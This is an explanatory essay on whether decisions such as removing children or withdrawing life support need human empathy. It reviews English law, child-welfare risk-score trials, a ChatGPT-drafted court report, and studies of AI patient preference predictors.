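# Decisions that call for human empathy, and whether machines can be trained to make them

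## The claim that some decisions need human empathy

On 27 November 2024 Sir Geoffrey Vos gave the Blackstone Lecture at Pembroke College, Oxford. He was then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice and second most senior judge in England and Wales, and had been urging lawyers to use artificial intelligence (AI) since before ChatGPT appeared. In the lecture he named four decisions that he thought society would refuse to hand to a machine: taking a child away from its parents, switching off a life support machine, treating a murder as less serious because of provocation, and weighing emotional mitigation at sentencing. (Mitigation means facts about the offence or the offender that count towards a lighter sentence.) In his view, these decisions are different because they need human empathy. Whether he was right is partly a legal question about what such decisions require of the person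 making them, and partly an empirical question about what machines can learn to do and what people will accept.

Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, placed the four among the cases he called "peculiarly human", at the far end of a spectrum of tasks that machines can do, or soon will. At the other end he put broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or the damages for a personal injury. He expected people to be fairly relaxed about these, since the algorithms would be fairly transparent and a human judge could correct mistakes on appeal. In the middle he put legal advice and the writing of judgments. He worried that if an AI can write a judgment in minutes, and a judge needs days or weeks to check it, the judge may have little choice but to accept it. That concern has little to do with empathy.

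The spectrum is useful, but it combines two different orderings. The tasks get more complex from the pension to the judgment, then more emotional from the judgment to the life support machine. Complex tasks aren't always emotional. A tax appeal, for example, can be far more complicated than a sentencing hearing yet call for no empathy. So a machine that has mastered the tasks in the middle of the spectrum is not necessarily close to mastering those at the end.

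### Three claims in one

The passage on the four decisions is only a few lines long, and Vos made at least three claims in it:

1. People would not accept machines making these decisions, or perhaps even assisting with them.
2. The decisions depend on human empathy.
3. Machines do not have empathy and, for the moment, developers cannot easily train them to replicate it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. People might refuse a machine that would decide perfectly well because they want a person to answer for the result. They might also accept one that decides badly if it is quick and cheap. Vos offered the claim about acceptance as a guess at what most people would "probably say now". He cited no survey for it, though a survey or an experiment could test it. Testing the claim that the decisions depend on empathy means looking closely at what the law requires of the decision-maker.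 If a court only has to work out what is best for a child, a judge who feels nothing might still get it right.

The claim about machines concerns both having empathy and replicating it, which are different, since an actor can replicate grief without feeling any. Vos did not say whether the decisions he meant need real empathy or only a good replica. If a replica is enough, the machine's lack of feeling does not matter, but if the decision needs real empathy, no success in training will help.

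Later in the lecture, in paragraph 43, Vos said that AI would "undoubtedly", and fairly soon, be able to do complex tasks involving "varying elements of human empathy" at least as reliably as people do. This is in tension with the earlier passage, but the two can be reconciled if his qualifier, "at the moment at least", means that machines cannot easily replicate empathy now but soon will. The objection that machines are incapable would then stop applying, leaving only the thought that they do not really have empathy and the wish that people should go on deciding anyway. Vos seems to have seen this, because the risk he described is that AI will end up deciding even the most empathetic of human questions if nobody acts, which would be a strange thing to fear if machines were bound to fail at it.

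He also doubted that empathy could mark the boundary. He suggested, as a starting point for debate, a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence, but said it was hard to identify those decisions. An injured pedestrian who gets less from the machine than she hoped for may be upset by a purely arithmetical award, and many of the legal questions in the middle of the spectrum also involve some empathy. He was also not sure that empathy is the only reason people might have for keeping machines out. Lord Briggs, who joined the UK Supreme Court in 2017, has met the same difficulty. According to a summary by the law firm MFMac (2026), he thinks that AI cannot replicate every human characteristic, but the line between what an average person would let AI decide and what calls for human compassion is somewhat blurred.

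### The Durham revision

Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, told a conference at Durham University in May 2025 about a debate at his school on whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits. The prevailing view was that people would never stand for it, but now hardly anyone notices the cameras. He therefore called his earlier statement that people would never accept machines making empathetic decisions about their lives "perhaps too unequivocal". He was still not convinced that people would accept this easily, but he accepted others' argument that some people, though certainly not all, may prefer a machine precisely because it takes the emotion out of decisions about child custody or the end of a life.

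Vos was a little hard on himself, since the lecture had said only what most people would probably say. His concession covers only children and the end of life, and he said nothing similar about murder or sentencing. Custody cases are also usually disputes between two parents, which is different from the state removing a child from both.

The concession softens the claim about acceptance, but it also challenges the claim that the decision depends on empathy. A mother who suspects that the judge has taken against her, or a family that cannot bear to be the ones who choose, may want the emotion taken out. If so, they presumably think that emotion makes the decision worse, or at least harder to live with. In his own answer at Durham, Vos suggested that in end-of-life and children's cases the question may be less whether the court has reached the right answer than whether society "accepts and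 empathises with the outcome". On that view, the empathy that counts is partly the public's.

He still maintained that machines cannot actually show mercy or sympathy, and he used this to argue that an AI is probably not an "independent and impartial tribunal" under human rights law.

In his 2026 speeches, Vos further softened the claim about acceptance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), an address in Edinburgh, he said that young people do not share older lawyers' cautious and essentially hostile reaction to the idea of a machine deciding a case, though he gave no figures. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), delivered at the Old Bailey, he said that societies still have to resolve which judicial decisions humans should always make. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney that August, he said that no machine should decide a case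 unless the parties have freely agreed to it with full information. That rule is sensible for two companies arguing over an invoice, but it fits the four decisions badly because infants and unconscious patients cannot consent.

### What the word "empathy" covers

Vos used "empathy", "sympathy", "emotion" and "mercy" more or less interchangeably, as most people do. But they differ, and a machine might be capable of some and not others.

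Suppose a judge has to sentence a father who glanced at his phone while driving, crashed, and killed his daughter. He speaks in a flat voice and hardly looks up. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks and feels, as when the judge realises that the father sounds flat from shock, not indifference. *Affective empathy* is feeling something of what the other person feels, as when the judge's throat tightens as the father speaks. *Empathic concern* is caring about the man's welfare because of what he is going through, and the judge might ask whether anyone will be with him that night. *Sympathy* is being moved in his favour by his situation or character. *Mercy* is treating him less severely than the rules would allow, out of regard for his circumstances.

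These may all occur together in a humane judge, but they don't have to. A skilled fraudster has plenty of cognitive empathy but no concern. A judge might share the father's misery so fully that she loses track of the evidence. Another might feel deep sympathy and still pass the usual sentence, because she thinks he deserves no less than drivers who kill other people's children. A judge could also show mercy without feeling anything, reasoning that a man who has lost his daughter has already had much of his punishment.

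Sympathy is the problematic form of empathy because it depends on who is in front of the judge. A man who grieves in a way that puts people off may get less sympathy than he is due. Someone who wants a machine to take the emotion out of decisions is probably thinking of this, and could consistently still want the decision-maker to have cognitive empathy.

The distinctions also change what it means to say that machines lack empathy. Cognitive empathy is a task with right and wrong answers, so researchers can test a machine on it. Affective empathy and concern are inner states, and good performance does not settle whether a machine has them. Mercy falls in between. A machine can produce a lighter sentence, but calling that mercy implies that the machine acted out of regard for the defendant's circumstances. People will disagree about whether including those circumstances in the calculation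 is enough.

### What a language model is

The machines in this debate are now mostly *language models*, AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. A program then adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a written judgment or a letter of condolence.

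At that point the model is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples or rewards to change how it behaves. They may show it examples of good answers and adjust its numbers in the same way as before. Or they may have it write several answers, score each one, and adjust the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model, or a check against a known result.

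If raters prefer replies that sound kind, fine-tuning produces them. Developers can also reward decisions that match those of experienced judges, and they will get more of them if there are enough past cases to learn from. So training can aim directly at cognitive empathy and the outward signs of concern, which is the replica half of Vos's claim. But no part of this procedure tests for feelings, so it does little to settle the other half, whether the machine has any empathy of its own.

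### Machine-made and machine-assisted decisions

How much this matters in practice also depends on whether a machine makes the decision or helps a person make it. In a *machine-made decision*, the machine alone decides the case. The online marketplace eBay handles disputes largely this way. Vos reported in his Sydney lecture that it handles 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. In a *machine-assisted decision*, a person decides after a machine has summarised the material, scored it or recommended an answer. One example is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes, which drafts an award and its reasoning for a human arbitrator to review.

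Vos said he finds the line between the two the most difficult problem in this area. A judge who receives 1,000 recommendations will approve them under pressure of time and money. Vos had taken this point in 2024 from Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, who observed that an official can satisfy a rule requiring human decisions by signing a schedule that a machine has prepared. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed in September 2026 that having a human present is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports the committee's view that the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs real power to act on that view in the time available.

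AI assistance may also affect a decision earlier, before there is any recommendation to sign. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), examine how assistive AI may affect judicial perception, a judge's capacity to register and value the facts that matter in a case. This seems the more serious worry for decisions that depend on empathy. A summary of the father's hearing might record that he "showed little emotion", and a judge who read only the summary would miss the details that a perceptive judge could have noticed at the hearing.

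The argument from volume applies unevenly to Vos's four decisions. It hardly applies to disputes over life support, which seldom reach a court. When they do, a judge hears each one individually, often over days. Criminal courts, however, sentence people in large numbers, and Vos noted that China already has a machine-assisted model for sentencing. The removal of children falls somewhere between. A judge makes the final order, but by then social workers have made many smaller decisions about which families to look at.

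## Removing a child from its parents

Of Vos's four decisions, machines have probably come closest to this one, though they are used much earlier in the process than the judgment he had in mind. Several American counties use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect should lead to a visit. Months later, with far more evidence, a judge may have to decide whether the child can go home. How much the score shows about machines and empathy depends on what the judge's decision involves, which English law sets out in some detail.

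### The tests in an English court

Under section 31 of the *Children Act 1989*, a court can place a child in the care of a local authority only if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm". The harm must result either from care that falls short of what it would be reasonable to expect a parent to give, or from the child being beyond parental control. Lawyers call these conditions the threshold. Harm means ill-treatment or damage to health or development, which under the Act as amended includes damage from seeing or hearing someone else ill-treated.

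Part of the threshold is a question of fact, such as whether the father broke the baby's arm. The court decides this on the balance of probabilities, then treats the event as having happened or not. It disregards any suspicion that falls short of proof. "Likely to suffer" is a prediction, and the courts have set the bar for it fairly low. A real possibility of harm can be enough if it rests on proven facts and nobody could sensibly ignore it given how grave the harm would be. "Significant" is an evaluation that no measurement can settle. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, explains it as harm serious enough to justify the state intervening in a family's life.

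At this stage, cognitive empathy matters mostly for judging emotional harm. A four-year-old who sits quietly and does as he is told may be content, or he may have learned that noise gets somebody hurt. There is a right answer, and cognitive empathy helps the decision-maker find it. Sympathy for the parent has no formal role. The Act refers to the care one could reasonably expect from "a parent", not from this parent, so the court can find the threshold met even when a mother does her best but can't keep her child safe.

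Meeting the threshold only gives the court the power to act. The child's welfare then becomes its paramount consideration, and section 1 of the Act lists seven matters to take into account:

- the child's wishes and feelings, in the light of the child's age and understanding
- the child's physical, emotional and educational needs
- the likely effect of a change in circumstances
- the child's age, sex, background and other relevant characteristics
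- any harm the child has suffered or is at risk of suffering
- how capable the parents are of meeting the child's needs
- the other orders the court could make

Some of these are facts, such as the child's age. Several are predictions, such as how she would respond to a move or whether her mother will stay sober. Weighing them against each other is a value judgment, and the Act contains no formula for it.

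The reference to feelings makes cognitive empathy part of the legal test. A seven-year-old who tells her social worker that she wants to go home may miss her mother, worry about who is looking after her mother, or be repeating what her mother told her to say. The right court order depends on which it is. Parents' states of mind matter too, because they are evidence of how the parents will behave in the future. A father who lies to social workers because he is terrified of losing his son may become honest once the case is over, but one who lies because he sees nothing wrong in what he did probably won't.

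If the plan is adoption against the parents' wishes, the court must also decide whether such a drastic step is proportionate. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (A Child) (FC)* (2013), usually called *Re B*. The local authority had taken the baby into care at birth, so the case concerned possible future harm, which was emotional or psychological. The justices agreed that adoption is a last resort but worded the test differently. Three said it is justified only when "nothing else will do", Lord Wilson required a "high degree of justification", and Lord Clarke spoke of necessity. The court upheld the order, with Lady Hale dissenting.

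In *Nothing Else Will Do*, a lecture he gave as a Court of Appeal judge, McFarlane (2016) said that family lawyers and social workers had got themselves into "a fair old spin" over the phrase, and that some thought the courts were against adoption. Child Protection Resource's *And what do we mean by 'nothing else will do'?* explains that a 2016 case, *Re W*, confirmed that the phrase is the wrong test when a court is choosing between two suitable homes.

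Judging proportionality is almost entirely a matter of evaluation. By this stage the judge has found the facts and made the predictions, and must decide whether what the child stands to gain justifies ending her legal tie to her parents. The parents' loss matters in its own right, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects their family life as well as the child's. A judge who had no idea what it is like to lose a child would be badly placed to weigh that loss, but the test does not require the judge to feel it.

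So if Vos meant that the decision depends on affective empathy, the English tests don't support him. They do require a lot of cognitive empathy, which a machine might learn. Evaluation is the harder problem for a developer, because in *Re B* five very senior judges considered the same findings and disagreed on the result. The developer could reward a model for matching the majority, but that would teach it to predict what judges do, without settling whether the majority was right.

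### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-studied machine in child protection helps workers decide whether to investigate a family, a much more modest task than deciding whether to remove a child. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated risk model to help child protection workers make decisions. State law requires the county to investigate reports that allege abuse. For the remaining reports, about 85% of the total and mostly about neglect, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor approves the decision.

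The tool is a statistical formula, not a language model, and it turns county records into a score from 1 to 20. The records cover everyone named in the report, including parents and other children in the home. They include earlier reports to child protection, dealings with the courts, the jail and other county services, and details from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. For each child, the formula estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, a high-risk notice appears in place of the number, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval *not* to investigate.

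The county wants to predict harm, but much of it never reaches the county's records. Every removal is recorded, so the county predicts removal instead. An earlier version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models* (2024). Removal is open to a similar objection, since it measures what officials and courts did. Still, there is some evidence that the score tracks real danger. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) cites research with medical records in which the 5% of children at highest predicted risk had about ten times the rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide of the half at lowest risk.

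Investigators and caseworkers never see the tool's score. They visit the home, talk to teachers and relatives, and form their own view, and only a court can take the child away. The news agency AP found that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the score either, so they can't tell what part it played in the decision to investigate.

An English court could not use such a score to find the threshold met. The score is partly based on past reports, so a malicious or mistaken report can raise it even if nobody ever proved the report true. The court would have to disregard that report entirely.

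### What a high score means for one family

Serious harm is rare even among reported families, which limits what any score can show about one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county receives reports about 10,000 families, and that in 300 of them a parent will seriously harm a child within two years. A tool flags 80% of those 300 families and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
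|---|---|---|---|
| Would seriously harm a child | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Would never harm a child | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Four out of five flagged families (970 of 1,210) would never have harmed a child. Still, a flagged family is nearly seven times as likely to be dangerous as the average family, so the tool isn't a bad one. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more safe families than dangerous ones. Halving the error rate among safe families, to 5%, would still leave two false alarms for every correct flag.

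Real scores have the same problem. In a similar tool used in Colorado, a child with a score of 15 has a 14% chance of being removed within two years. A child with the top score of 20 has a 48% chance, so even at that score slightly more than half the children stay at home.

A one-in-five chance may be enough to justify a visit, which can be frightening and intrusive but usually produces evidence that can clear the family. Removing the children from 1,210 homes to protect those in 240 would be indefensible. A score that helps the county decide whom to visit can therefore be far from adequate for a judge deciding whether to remove a child.

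### What workers did with the scores

A technical fault let researchers test whether screeners simply obey the tool. After the launch, the formula received some of the county's records as zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

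The screeners often noticed when a score was too low. When a referral showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the time if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the time otherwise. They did less well with false alarms, though they still showed some independent judgment. They investigated 57% of the families that had a high-risk flag only because of the fault, compared with 66% of the families with a high-risk flag overall.

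The corrections are weak evidence of empathy, because ordinary diligence may explain them. The screeners had heard about the allegation itself and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and her colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at catching its mistakes.

The best evidence on whether any of this helps children comes from a trial of the Colorado tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which ran in one large county between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. They could look up the tool's score for households chosen at random, but for the others it displayed nothing. The score summarised only the family's history and not the new allegation, which the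 team had just heard read aloud.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit that often accompany maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower where teams had access to the score. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but even children who went into foster care during the trial were only 0.46 standard deviations above the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this result on its own was not quite statistically significant.

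The improvement came from how teams with the score chose among families with similar scores. The children they did not investigate turned out to be safer, even though the teams investigated no more families overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes contained more about who had custody, which other children were in the home, and what had recently changed. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases. One plausible explanation is that the teams spent less time searching old files and could give more attention to what was happening in the home now, which the tool had no information about.

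Grimon and Mills could not run a trial group in which the tool decided alone, because the law requires some allegations to be investigated regardless of the score. They simulated one instead. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the simulated outcomes for children were no better than those achieved when workers used the score.

A more recent trial suggests that a risk score can affect which children are removed from their parents even when it is used only to direct attention. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Where supervisors could see the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that drop may have occurred because children in foster care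 were no longer in the homes that people had been reporting.

### The dispute over race

Black people make up about 13% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its child protection office involve a Black child. Critics feared that a tool trained on past decisions would repeat any bias in them. Research on the tool seems at first to conflict, mainly because researchers have compared it with different things.

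Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others compared the decisions of workers who used the tool with those the tool would have produced alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives revised figures based on corrected county data. If the tool had decided every discretionary case, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. In this simulation, relying on the tool alone would also have led to more investigations overall, which may account for some of the difference. The original paper had reported that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. On the corrected data it was slightly less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was better.

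Rittenhouse and her colleagues compared almost 80,000 referrals in the county from before and after the tool was introduced, covering 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. That gap then narrowed by about 3 points, mostly among the high-risk referrals where investigation became the default. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in the county, though the removals result held when they used a comparison group of cases that the tool could not affect. Figures from Stapleton and colleagues, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of referrals, show a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1.

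These findings are compatible, since the tool alone could be more unequal than the workers while workers with the tool are somewhat more even-handed than they were without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone comparison as purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to run unsupervised. That seems fair for a county deciding whether to adopt one, but the comparison is relevant to whether a machine should make such decisions by itself. The Colorado simulation also found a disparity. With the number of investigations held constant, the tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did.

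In 2026, Rittenhouse and her colleagues still described the Allegheny tool in the present tense and called the version introduced in 2019 the latest. Oregon dropped its own screening algorithm in 2022, while other counties in Pennsylvania, Colorado and California have adopted similar scores. The US government now appears to favour them. The think tank FREOPP reported in June 2026 that the federal child welfare agency had published a brief that year on the opportunities such models offer.

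### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

A language model can affect a judge's decision much more directly than a screening score does, because it can write the reports the judge reads. In December 2023, the child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria told the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, that one of the department's workers had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the case.

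The parents of a young child faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already made interim orders removing the child, and the report was meant to help it decide on longer-term protection. One passage recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents used to support the child's development. The department also complained that the text reduced violent and sexual behaviour to "alleged misconduct" and described the adults far too positively.

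Anyone who had pictured the child's life in that house would have recognised the doll as a warning. OVIC attributed the mistake to language models in general, which in its view do not reason or understand context. That explanation is less convincing for the models of 2026, which would very probably notice the contradiction if they had the whole file. But nobody could recover what the worker typed in. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and turn bullet points into polished paragraphs. If the notes about toys went in without the notes about the father, even a perceptive reader would have made the same mistake.

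The human check also failed. The team manager reviewed and signed the report, the kind of nominal approval that worried Clément and Vos. A department lawyer noticed the strange language about a week later, on the day of a hearing. The department withdrew the report and submitted another, and OVIC found that the errors had not changed the outcome for the child.

It may not have been an isolated case. The department reviewed a year of work by the same unit and found 100 cases with signs of ChatGPT use. Nearly 900 employees across the department, about 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The American trials offer little guidance on this kind of use because they tested a number that workers could compare with their own information. A fluent draft is harder to compare in this way because the evidence in it has already been selected and described.

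OVIC found that both the inaccuracies and the disclosure of the family's details to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, seriously breached the state's privacy rules. It ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools and to block access to 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026.

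## Withdrawing life support

A family court that removes a child can later send the child home, but nobody can undo the withdrawal of a ventilator. Even so, doctors and philosophers have proposed a machine for this decision in some detail. It would work out what an unconscious patient would have chosen. The patient's likely choice carries more weight in some legal systems than in others.

### Best interests in English law

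In England and Wales, an adult who is able to decide can refuse any treatment, including life support. She can also refuse it in advance, in a signed and witnessed document, or appoint an attorney with the power to refuse it for her. If she has done neither and can no longer decide, her doctors decide, and a judge decides any dispute that cannot be settled otherwise. Being a relative does not by itself give anyone the power to decide for her.

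The test is what is in the patient's best interests. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed doctors to stop tube-feeding Anthony Bland, who had been in a vegetative state since the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. An Alberta judge drew on the case in 2012, according to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow. One of the Law Lords had said that the issue was whether prolonging the patient's life by continuing the treatment was in his best interests, rather than whether it was in his best interests to die. On this approach, doctors must justify continuing treatment rather than stopping it.

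Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how to apply the test to adults. The decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also consult the people who care for her, where practicable, and must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. In *Aintree v James* (2013), about a musician who had spent months in intensive care, Lady Hale said that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. The law therefore explicitly requires cognitive empathy. But she also said that the patient's likely attitude is only one component of the decision, so English judges do not simply choose what he would have chosen.

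A young child may have no earlier wishes to consult. Charlie Gard was born in August 2016 with a rare genetic disease and was soon on a ventilator at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment. His doctors thought the treatment would not help and that he might be in pain. The parents argued that a court could overrule them only if their plan was likely to cause him significant harm, a test much like the threshold for taking a child into care. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in a judgment by McFarlane and held that the child's best interests decide the matter. Charlie died in July 2017, after the hospital withdrew the ventilator.

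"Empathy" covers two questions in these cases. The first is what the patient would want. That question has an answer, at least for most adults, so somebody might be able to predict it. The second is whether it is good for this life to continue, and information about the patient's preferences can't settle that for a baby who has never had any. Charlie's parents and doctors disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the treatment could work. If they had agreed on every fact, they could still have disagreed about whether a life like his was worth prolonging. According to an article in LawNow, judges in such cases must leave "their own emotions and values" at the courtroom door. A judge can perhaps set aside emotions, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer the second question without relying on some values.

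### Asking what the patient would have chosen

In many other places, including much of North America, the law gives the decision to a *surrogate*, a person who decides for a patient who cannot. Kerr and Gruben (2019), in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, describe the usual arrangement. The law ranks the candidates, often starting with anyone the patient appointed, then a spouse, adult child, parent or sibling. The surrogate must follow the patient's known wishes or, failing those, the patient's known values and beliefs. If these are unknown too, the surrogate considers the patient's best interests. Lawyers use the term *substituted judgment* for deciding as the patient would have.

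*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on whether preference prediction could extend to children, divides substituted judgment into a factual claim about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to follow that decision. A machine that predicts preferences can help only with the factual claim, and in a surrogate system the law has already accepted the moral one.

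At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Advance directives, in which people record their wishes beforehand, would help, but only 40% of the patients had completed one in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, which followed 748 surrogates of intensive care patients.

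Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient wants. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that had tested them. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains that researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked whether they would want treatments such as ventilation. Each surrogate then independently predicted the patient's answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. That is a poor result for people who mostly know the patient well, though some later writers go too far in describing it as no better than chance.

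One reason is that surrogates decide partly from their own point of view. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for patients with the disease. Occasionally a surrogate also has a personal stake in the decision. In the Alberta case, the parents of a two-year-old with irreversible brain damage wanted her kept alive, but the judge gave their wishes little weight. They were in custody over her condition and would probably have faced a charge of murder or manslaughter if she died.

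*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Nobody should therefore expect a surrogate or a machine to predict patients' preferences with close to 100% accuracy.

A 2011 review by Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid also found that making such decisions distressed at least a third of surrogates, often for months and sometimes for years. Many felt guilty or doubted whether they had decided correctly. A surrogate with strong affective empathy may suffer more than most without predicting any better.

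### From surveys to a patient's own emails

Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical remedy, the *patient preference predictor*. Treatment preferences correlate to some extent with characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the proposal, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various scenarios. When a patient lost capacity, a model would compare her with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that she would want the treatment on offer.

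Wendler has suggested using the estimate as a default. In an interview with Kusterbeck, he imagined a doctor telling a surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team will follow the prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise. A daughter who had discussed dialysis with her father could overrule the prediction, while one who did not know what he would want could rely on it and feel less alone with the choice.

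Critics objected that a patient is not an average of people like her. In response, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and others proposed a personalised version in 2024, known as the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and interviews. Ideally she would have agreed to this while she was well. Her doctors would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want, then consider its answer with her family, along with everything else they knew. To protect her privacy, the model could run entirely on the hospital's own computers.

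In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, now including Rid and Wendler, answer the criticisms published up to then. They acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Their argument that personalised prediction could work rests mostly on tests of related systems.

### How well the predictors do

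The largest test on a life-or-death choice used conventional machine learning, not a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and others, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, one used information likely to be in health records, and one used richer data about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the respondents' own partners. Starke and his co-author Ralf Jox had earlier criticized the P4.

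That's an advantage over partners, though a modest one in absolute terms. Accuracy also depends on how evenly people's preferences divide. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals.

A language model appeared to do better in a much smaller study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people in Singapore each trained an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers inserted each participant's stated values and latest feedback into the model's instructions, without fine-tuning it. The participants then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they wanted resuscitation before they saw the agent's recommendation. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

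But in nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of the participant's first choice, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent matched people's first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. The nine reversals may be a good sign if the agent's reasoning helped people see what they really wanted. They may also mean that people are swayed by a well-written argument, in which case a high rate of agreement is little evidence of how well the agent predicts. An unconscious patient cannot be persuaded, so the 75% is the figure to compare with surrogates' accuracy, which the study did not measure.

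Other studies have tested how much a language model learns about an individual from examples of that person's choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng (2026) gave GPT-4 sample choices from 50 synthetic patients, based on real cancer patients' choices, and it predicted further choices correctly 70.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, but hardly improved with more. Cheng describes the results as comparable to those of surrogates, apparently meaning their published average accuracy rather than that of a group tested on the same choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), which set out to test GPT-4 on kidney transplant decisions, points out that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients had very similar preferences. A model can do well on such data by learning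 what the typical patient wants.

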